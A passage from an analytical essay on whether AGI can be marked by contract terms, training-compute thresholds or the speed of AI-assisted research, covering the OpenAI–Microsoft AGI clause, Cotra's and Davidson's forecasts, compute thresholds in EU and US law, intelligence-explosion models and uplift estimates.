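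In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Until AGI, Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure would be the only host of its programming interface. OpenAI would also share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The new terms thus reduced both what Microsoft would lose if AGI were declared and OpenAI's power to declare it alone.

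A panel solves the problem of bias, but it still needs a definition. The announcement named no criteria, and Scientific American's writer asked how the experts were supposed to decide. In September 2026 they would have had the same evidence as everyone else: a model that had two scores on one benchmark, was impressive at mathematics and showed disappointing judgement. Billions of dollars would have depended on whether they counted results obtained with the harness.

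They never had to decide, because the agreement changed first. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, confirms that this ended the AGI clause.

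Both companies had commercial reasons for the change. OpenAI had made agreements with Amazon and Google, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, so exclusivity had become an obstacle. Microsoft was also working with Anthropic and wanted to rely less on OpenAI. Wes Miller, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thought the new terms might help distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking in its customers. The end of the clause shows that fixed dates suited both companies better than a test whose result neither could predict, but given these commercial reasons, it doesn't prove that they had given up on defining AGI.

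Brockman made his remarks about the AGI era a little over four months later. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept. Huxiu does not infer a motive from the order of events, and there may not have been one. But under the earlier terms, the same remark from OpenAI's president could have raised the question of whether the company was declaring AGI, which would have required a panel to convene and put Microsoft's exclusive rights at risk. By September such a remark had no contractual consequences, so OpenAI could use the word less carefully.

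The history suggests that when money depends on a disputed threshold, the parties have to agree in advance on the evidence that will settle the matter, and neither should be able to produce or withhold that evidence at will. OpenAI's charter definition met neither condition. The limits on computing power in the October 2025 agreement came closer, because the companies could apply them without agreeing on what intelligence is. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, but its models would be subject to these limits if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared. The limits were well above the computing power that the leading models of the time had used.

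## Can an amount of computing power mark it?

Forecasters and lawmakers both like compute because people can count it. Forecasters want to know how much compute it will take to train transformative AI and when somebody will be able to afford it, while lawmakers want to know which of this year's models need a closer look. A rough figure may be good enough for lawmakers even if it is of little use to forecasters.

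### Biological anchors

Researchers have used computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive for almost 40 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain by operations per second, and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method and both predicted the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

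In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) considers one route to transformative AI, in which many copies of a single model would change the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimates the compute needed to train such a model, rather than to run it, with the algorithms of 2020. She then estimates the year in which a developer could pay for that compute.

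Her main estimate of the compute starts from the brain:

1. Cotra's central estimate is that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. She allowed the model ten times as many, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated.
2. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
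3. Larger models need more training examples. Cotra used results from machine learning to estimate how many examples a model of this size would need.
4. She multiplied the number of examples by the compute that each one takes.

As a formula, this is

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>α</sup>

*F* is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in a second. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and α describe how the number of examples grows with *P*. *H* is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. This is almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be years for one that plans a research programme.

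Compute is proportional to *H*, so moving from a horizon of one second to one year raises the requirement about 30 million-fold. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She thought models trained on short horizons could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of valuable human work, including customer service and some programming. But a transformative model might need abilities that evolution had shaped over whole generations.

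She therefore used three ranges of horizon length and added three other ways of estimating compute from biology. Epoch AI gives the median and weight for each in a guide to the report.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
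| Genome | Brain-level computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

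The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. She gave little weight to the lifetime anchor because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. That anchor also implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used enough compute for transformative AI.

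To estimate when developers could afford these amounts, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

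### How the forecast fared

The date now looks about 20 years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026. Most of the error came from underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose model came later, expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to a comparison by John Crox that the review uses. Physical compute contributed a factor of 3.6, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0, where they had assumed about 1.3.

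Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise directly for a task that no model had yet performed. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements.

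A simple calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. The table shows roughly when the largest training run would reach each anchor if effective compute grew from there at a constant rate. (Cotra's own projection had growth slow down in later decades.)

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
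| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2038 |

Although the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, the choice of anchor can move the date by only 23 years at the slower growth rate and 13 years at the faster one. The growth rate mattered more than the nematodes, which critics spent a lot of effort on.

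The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to finding the error at the time. He argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two assumptions, chiefly that compute would keep getting cheaper, and only briefly mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra had used fixed values for uncertain trends, which made the forecast overconfident. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected some new approach to AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such approach had appeared by early 2026, though Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late.

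Cotra's central idea, that more compute and better algorithms would keep producing better models, has held up well, but this supports her anchors less strongly. Kurzweil and Legg used a much cruder method and chose a date closer than Cotra's to what many forecasters now expect, which shows that a poor argument can still produce a good date. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

### Davidson's model of the last stretch

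In Cotra's model, transformative AI arrives when a training run is large enough. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long the change would take once it was under way. The period runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. Davidson estimated that automating the first 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

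The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the product of three quantities:

Effective compute = quality of software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of physical compute and software efficiency. If better software halves the operations needed for the same result, effective compute doubles, just as it would if the developer bought twice as many chips.

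Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take roughly eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment lengthened this to 12 years.

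But AI that does a fifth of all cognitive work would also help design chips and algorithms, and its profits would pay for larger training runs. With this feedback, Davidson's best-guess scenario took about five years. Across many runs of the model with different assumptions, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from ten months to 12.5 years. His median date for AI that could perform all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same training requirements. He expected superintelligence less than a year after that.

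Like Cotra's date, the 2043 date has moved earlier. When Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. The three-year estimate is harder to check, because nobody measures what share of cognitive tasks AI could automate, a difficulty Davidson acknowledged. The model also leaves out shortages of data and delays between developing a system and deploying it.

Davidson distinguishes AI that can *perform* a task from AI that can *automate* it. Automation also requires enough computing power to run a copy for every worker the AI replaces. A brilliant model that a company could afford to run only a few hundred times would be an impressive scientific result but would have little effect on the economy. Training compute does not measure this difference, so even an accurate forecast of the necessary training run would leave out part of what makes AI transformative.

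### What effective compute measures

Effective compute doesn't avoid the disagreements about how to measure intelligence. To say that algorithms have become three times as efficient, somebody has to compare two equally capable models, and that requires a measure of capability. Algorithms have improved much faster when the measure is performance on the hardest problems that models can solve than when it is accuracy at recognising pictures.

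The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts rest on effective compute, made this point in its August 2026 update. It added that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". By default, its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

The group still assumes in its model that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the index, and that better software adds more points every year. In August the leading score was 161, and it was rising by 15 points a year. Compute remains useful for explaining why capability rises and for estimating what would happen if governments or companies restricted it. But the people who forecast from effective compute use test results to measure how far AI has come.

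### Compute in law

Legislators have used two round numbers: 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and 10<sup>26</sup> in American measures.

| Measure | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus a minimum training cost | Vetoed |
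| California SB 53 (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California and New York combine compute with company size. A developer whose model passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations has the heaviest duties only if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The revenue test spares a university that obtains enough chips to train such a model, but it also means that identical models can fall under different rules.

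The laws do not all count the same operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of general data. The EU counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. As developers use more of their compute in later stages of training, these differences affect more models.

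Europe debated for much of 2025 and 2026 whether its figure was out of date. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can change the figure without a new law. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU then amended the AI Act in July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force.

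### A first filter

Like Heim and Koessler, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold in these laws as a first filter, since a regulator can't run detailed safety tests on every model. Supporters of the laws do not think that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The article's case rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Useful abilities, however, can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because tests give no credit for nearly correct answers. The article argues that being nearly correct is often worthless, in arithmetic as in driving. In either case, a regulator who waits for tests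 to reveal a dangerous ability may find it only after training has finished, while a compute threshold identifies an unusually large run in advance.

The filter can select a harmless model, and the developer then has to do some testing and paperwork. It can also miss a dangerous one, such as a small model that specialises in designing proteins, and then nobody will examine that model unless another rule applies. Missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, and better algorithms, heavier use of inference compute and distillation all make it more common.

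### Algorithms, inference and distillation

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two. The requirement drops to 10<sup>25</sup> after about two years and one month, though this time depends heavily on the rate of improvement.

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for compute needs to fall tenfold |
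|---|---|---|
| Assumption in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts | 1.3-fold | 8.8 years |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| Doubling every nine months, from *The role of compute thresholds* | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Leading AI models, from data up to 2025 | 3.0-fold | 2.1 years |

The threefold rate is the most recent of these estimates, but it may already be too low. The AI Futures Project believes that AI has begun to speed up AI research noticeably, which would make algorithms improve faster.

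European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. At the threefold rate, a capability that needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP then would need only about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> three years later. If the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, the EU should have lowered its threshold about 27-fold. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should have risen with the size of the largest training runs. At 3.6-fold a year, it would now be almost 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and the gap grows more than tenfold each year. France and Germany are right that 10<sup>25</sup> no longer identifies the most advanced models, and their critics can reply that models trained with much less computing power can now do what worried legislators in 2023.

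There is a good argument for following the frontier. A developer with a very large budget can use the better algorithms too, so the largest training runs will usually reach a new capability first. If regulators examine the resulting models, they can learn about the capability before many others copy it, though the copies will still need separate measures.

Inference compute also weakens the filter. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort. Its training compute was the same at both settings, so a training threshold would not distinguish them. A legislator could add a limit on inference, but it would be much harder to apply because customers decide how long to run a model after release, whereas developers know how much compute they plan to use for training. *The role of compute thresholds* notes that total inference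 compute across all customers can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A high total alone would not show whether a billion people were asking for recipes or one laboratory was running a model for months on a dangerous problem.

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student needs much less compute than the teacher because most of the compute-intensive learning took place in the teacher's training. Suppose one company uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a teacher, and another uses the teacher's answers to train a student with 10<sup>24</sup>. The student may have much of the teacher's ability in programming or chemistry, yet it falls below every threshold in the table of laws.

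The EU's method of counting helps a little, since it includes the compute used to generate artificial data. But producing the teacher's answers takes far less compute than training the teacher, so the student will usually stay under the limit. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Both approaches require officials to know about the model, whereas an automatic threshold was supposed to make developers report their models themselves.

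### What experts thought

In autumn 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford invited 379 experts to take a survey on thresholds, and 166 took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
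| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Developers that pass a compute threshold should do further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. Responses to that statement had a standard deviation of 0.97, the highest of the survey's 98 statements, although several others came close. The experts broadly agreed, however, that compute is a poor measure of risk, and many who accepted it as a filter did not want it used for anything more.

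Support for using compute to select systems for scrutiny also differed by sector. Experts outside the private sector were in favor, with a mean of 0.79, while those inside it were slightly against, at −0.17. Private-sector experts may know more about how easily developers can do without compute, or they may not want their employers' models selected. The survey can't separate these explanations, and only about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked in private companies.

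The experts preferred capability thresholds but agreed, with a mean of 1.21, that the weaknesses of existing tests make such thresholds hard to set and apply. Schuett and colleagues collected the answers just as the first reasoning models were appearing, before heavy use of inference compute had become normal. A new survey might find less support for training compute. It might also find less confidence in capability tests, given how much Astra's scores depended on its software.

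### Growth instead of a level

A threshold set at a fixed amount of compute goes out of date, so the growth rate of compute may be a better marker. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to work. It compares OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 with the time horizons of AI agents and finds that both grew roughly exponentially. In the paper's model, which covers compute for training and for experiments, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, horizons would take twice as long to double.

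A steady growth rate in computing power cannot mark a date. *The role of compute thresholds* estimates that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. The clearest change of pace came around 2010, when deep learning took off, and few people would date transformative AI from then. Capability sped up later. Astral Codex Ten puts a bend in the trend for time horizons at around 2024 and links it to models that use more compute while answering. METR's doubling time for those horizons has since fallen from about seven months to 3.6. If growth in compute alone explained this, a fourfold yearly increase would have had to become almost fifteenfold. Compute for the leading models has grown much more slowly than that, so someone who tracked only training compute would probably have missed the acceleration.

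Growth in compute also depends on money, chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If all 20 million worked together at 40% of full speed, they would pass the European threshold in about 20 minutes and the American one in three and a half hours. In three months they would perform about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. If a developer used 10<sup>27</sup> operations for a training run in 2026 and 3.6 times as many each year after, by early 2030 it would need as many operations as this entire stock could perform in three months.

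An H100 uses up to 700 watts of power, so 20 million of them would need up to 14 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of 14 large nuclear reactors. At the H100's efficiency, ten times as much computing power would take up to 140 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average electricity use in the United States. Newer chips would need less because they do more work per watt.

For the next few years, the leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's stock of chips grows by taking a larger share of it, as Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to do. Once their share is large, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry builds chips and power plants, and Epoch thinks that continued scaling would then require an economic transformation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown sooner. Larger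 data centres take longer to build, and investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see returns from one generation of models before they pay for the next.

People have predicted such limits before. A 2018 study estimated that the trend in training compute would last another 3.5 to 10 years, and a 2022 study extended this to 8 to 18 years. Meanwhile, the number of very large models has kept rising. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

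If Epoch is right about the limits, growth in compute could become useful evidence in the 2030s of whether AI is transforming the economy. Several more years of growth at the present rate would then be possible only if AI were already earning enough to pay for a very large part of the world's new industrial capacity, which would be good evidence that it is. A slowdown would be harder to interpret. It might mean that AI had disappointed its investors, or only that electrical transformers and turbines take a long time to build while algorithms continue to improve on the chips already installed.

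## Can the speed of AI research mark it?

Growth in training compute alone doesn't seem enough to explain the recent acceleration in time horizons. AI may have contributed, because developers now use it to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. Some researchers therefore think the transition begins when AI shortens the time it takes to build better AI. Anything that depends on more capable AI could then arrive sooner.

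The mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version of this in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that the argument assumes the process repeats, with each machine building a better one. An explosion also requires each round of improvement to come faster than the last. Progress will slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them.

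The AI Futures Project uses two milestones on the way to such machines. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides programming skill, a superhuman AI researcher must match a top human team's judgement about what to study, how to design experiments and what the results mean, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

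Both definitions describe a choice that companies are unlikely to face, since a company can keep both its engineers and its AI. Observers have to measure something else, such as how much faster the engineers work with AI, and infer from it which the company would choose.

### The condition for an explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research but the number of chips stayed the same. They begin with an imaginary laboratory with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the laboratory's software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

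Whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder the work gets. If the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

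Eth and Davidson express this condition with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software counts as having doubled when AI can do twice as much cognitive work on the same chips, whether because more copies can run or because each copy is more capable. The effect on speed follows in a few steps:

1. For software to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>.
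2. Each doubling therefore needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much effort as the one before.
3. Because software has doubled in the meantime, the same chips supply twice as much research effort each month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>, times as long as the last.

When *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and progress is exponential. The table shows what other values would mean if the first doubling took one month.

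| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 16 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 100 days |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 month |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days |

If *r* stayed at 2, there would be infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half months. Nobody expects this, because a fixed stock of chips must have some limit to what it can do, and *r* has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be only slightly above human ability, so software could improve a great deal before reaching it.

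Progress could also be very fast for a while before it fizzles. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems were already improving roughly this fast in 2025 with the help of more chips, but in this scenario the systems would be as capable as human researchers from the start.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses *r*, but for the exponent in an equation where AI capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*<sup>*r*</sup>. In Eth and Davidson's notation that exponent is 2 − 1/*r*, so the two versions of *r* are equal only at 1, the boundary between a fizzle and an explosion. The paper shows that growth can be faster than exponential without capability becoming infinite on a particular date. If capability grew at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, for example,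 each doubling would take less time than the last, but capability would still be finite at every date. A forecaster can therefore expect an intelligence explosion without expecting a mathematical singularity.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing past software improvements with the growth in human research effort. Eth and Davidson collected the following estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

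| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to the most advanced AI. Its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could either slow down or speed up. At 0.8 each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and at 2.4 it would take a third less time. The figure of 4 comes from dividing a 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this figure.

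All the estimates depend on a measure of research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI counted the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, so a student with one paper counted as much as a leading scientist working full time. The estimate also measures how much computing power developers needed to train a model, but the number of AI systems a laboratory can use as researchers depends on how much it needs to run one. Eth and Davidson reply that the two requirements have fallen at similar rates.

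Their own best guess is that *r* is between about 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the estimates because they allow up to a factor of two for new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, and perhaps another factor of two for improvements made after training. These adjustments are judgements, and without them the estimates are too close to 1 to settle the matter.

### Chips, training runs and human bottlenecks

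All these estimates come from years in which computing power was growing quickly. Researchers use chips to test their ideas, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from the added computing power. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might have far more ideas than it could test.

Suppose that labour and experiments contribute equally to research, and that both grew at the same rate in the past. If only labour grows now, *r* would halve. The estimate for image recognition would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, below the threshold of 1 for an intelligence explosion, and Eth and Davidson's range would become 0.5 to 2.

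Their main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments each time software efficiency doubles, then labour and experiments both keep growing and *r* stays at 1.4. But this works only if experiments that use less computing power remain informative. If researchers can learn something useful only by testing ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, those models may grow as fast as software efficiency does, and the same chips would run no more experiments than before. And if the number of experiments grew faster than the number of researchers in the past, which seems likely, the true *r* is lower in either case.

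Eth and Davidson are optimistic about small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also look for bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as fine-tuning. The GPT-4 example only partly supports their optimism, because it is easier to predict how a known method will perform at a larger scale than to find out which new method will still work at that scale.

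A better algorithm has little effect until somebody trains a model with it, which can take months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time one trip around the loop takes the generation time, and shows that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If a generation always took three months, there could be only four a year, however large each improvement was.

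More efficient algorithms can shorten training, but a developer who uses the gain for a shorter run can't also use it for a larger model. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in August 2026, the predicted takeoff slowed somewhat. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, also worried about slow steps that nobody had thought to model. So in a quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

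Some steps may also continue to need people. If AI did 95% of the work instantly, researchers could spend all their time on the remaining 5%, 20 times as much as before. Research could then go up to 20 times as fast, but no faster until AI could do the rest.

### Forecasting from uplift

Even with an exact value of *r*, nobody could tell when AI will be able to do all the work. The AI Futures Project used to forecast the Automated Coder from time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group's August forecast, instead gave most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, in this case coding at leading AI companies.

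Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. If *U* is the uplift today, *V* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and *d* is the doubling time in months, then

Months until an Automated Coder = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*V* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that today's uplift is 2x, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the uplift needed is 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the date at May 2028, but other inputs give quite different dates.

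| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Time until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months |

The uplift needed is largely a guess, but it affects the forecast less than the other inputs do. Replacing 20x with the 32x from the group's full model adds less than four months. Replacing the highest estimate of today's uplift with the lowest, with the same doubling time, adds more than two and a half years.

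A reader of the August forecast raised a more basic objection: an AI that makes engineers 20 times as fast might still produce nothing without them. On this view, forecasters need evidence of AI working independently, which no amount of uplift can replace. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, including those that people still do better. That is a reasonable long-term expectation, but it assumes an answer to the reader's objection.

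### Staff surveys and METR's trials

The high estimates of uplift come from Anthropic's employees. In September 2025 a group of heavy users of the company's coding tool gave a median estimate of 1.25x. In April 2026 the average estimate for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was 4x. Uplift minus one had grown 12-fold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend.

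Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate uplift minus one by the same proportion each time, the doubling time is still correct and only the current level is too high. But the two surveys covered different groups, and the first figure is a median while the second is a geometric mean, so the bias could have changed. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, two forecasters whose opinions he respects, thought uplift was growing more slowly.

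In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that the 4x figure is literally true. If it were, Anthropic would get as much from its AI as from having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings.

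The low estimates come from METR's trials, which compared experienced developers working with and without AI. In the first trial, in 2025, developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). This is good evidence against relying on what people say about their own speed. The models in the trial were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is poor evidence about the newer ones.

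METR's second trial found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but its February progress report (METR, 2026) called the method unreliable and said the true acceleration was probably larger. The people who benefited most from AI were the least willing to take part. The comparison required developers to work without AI, and many had become so reliant on it that they refused. Others kept some of their tasks out of the study.

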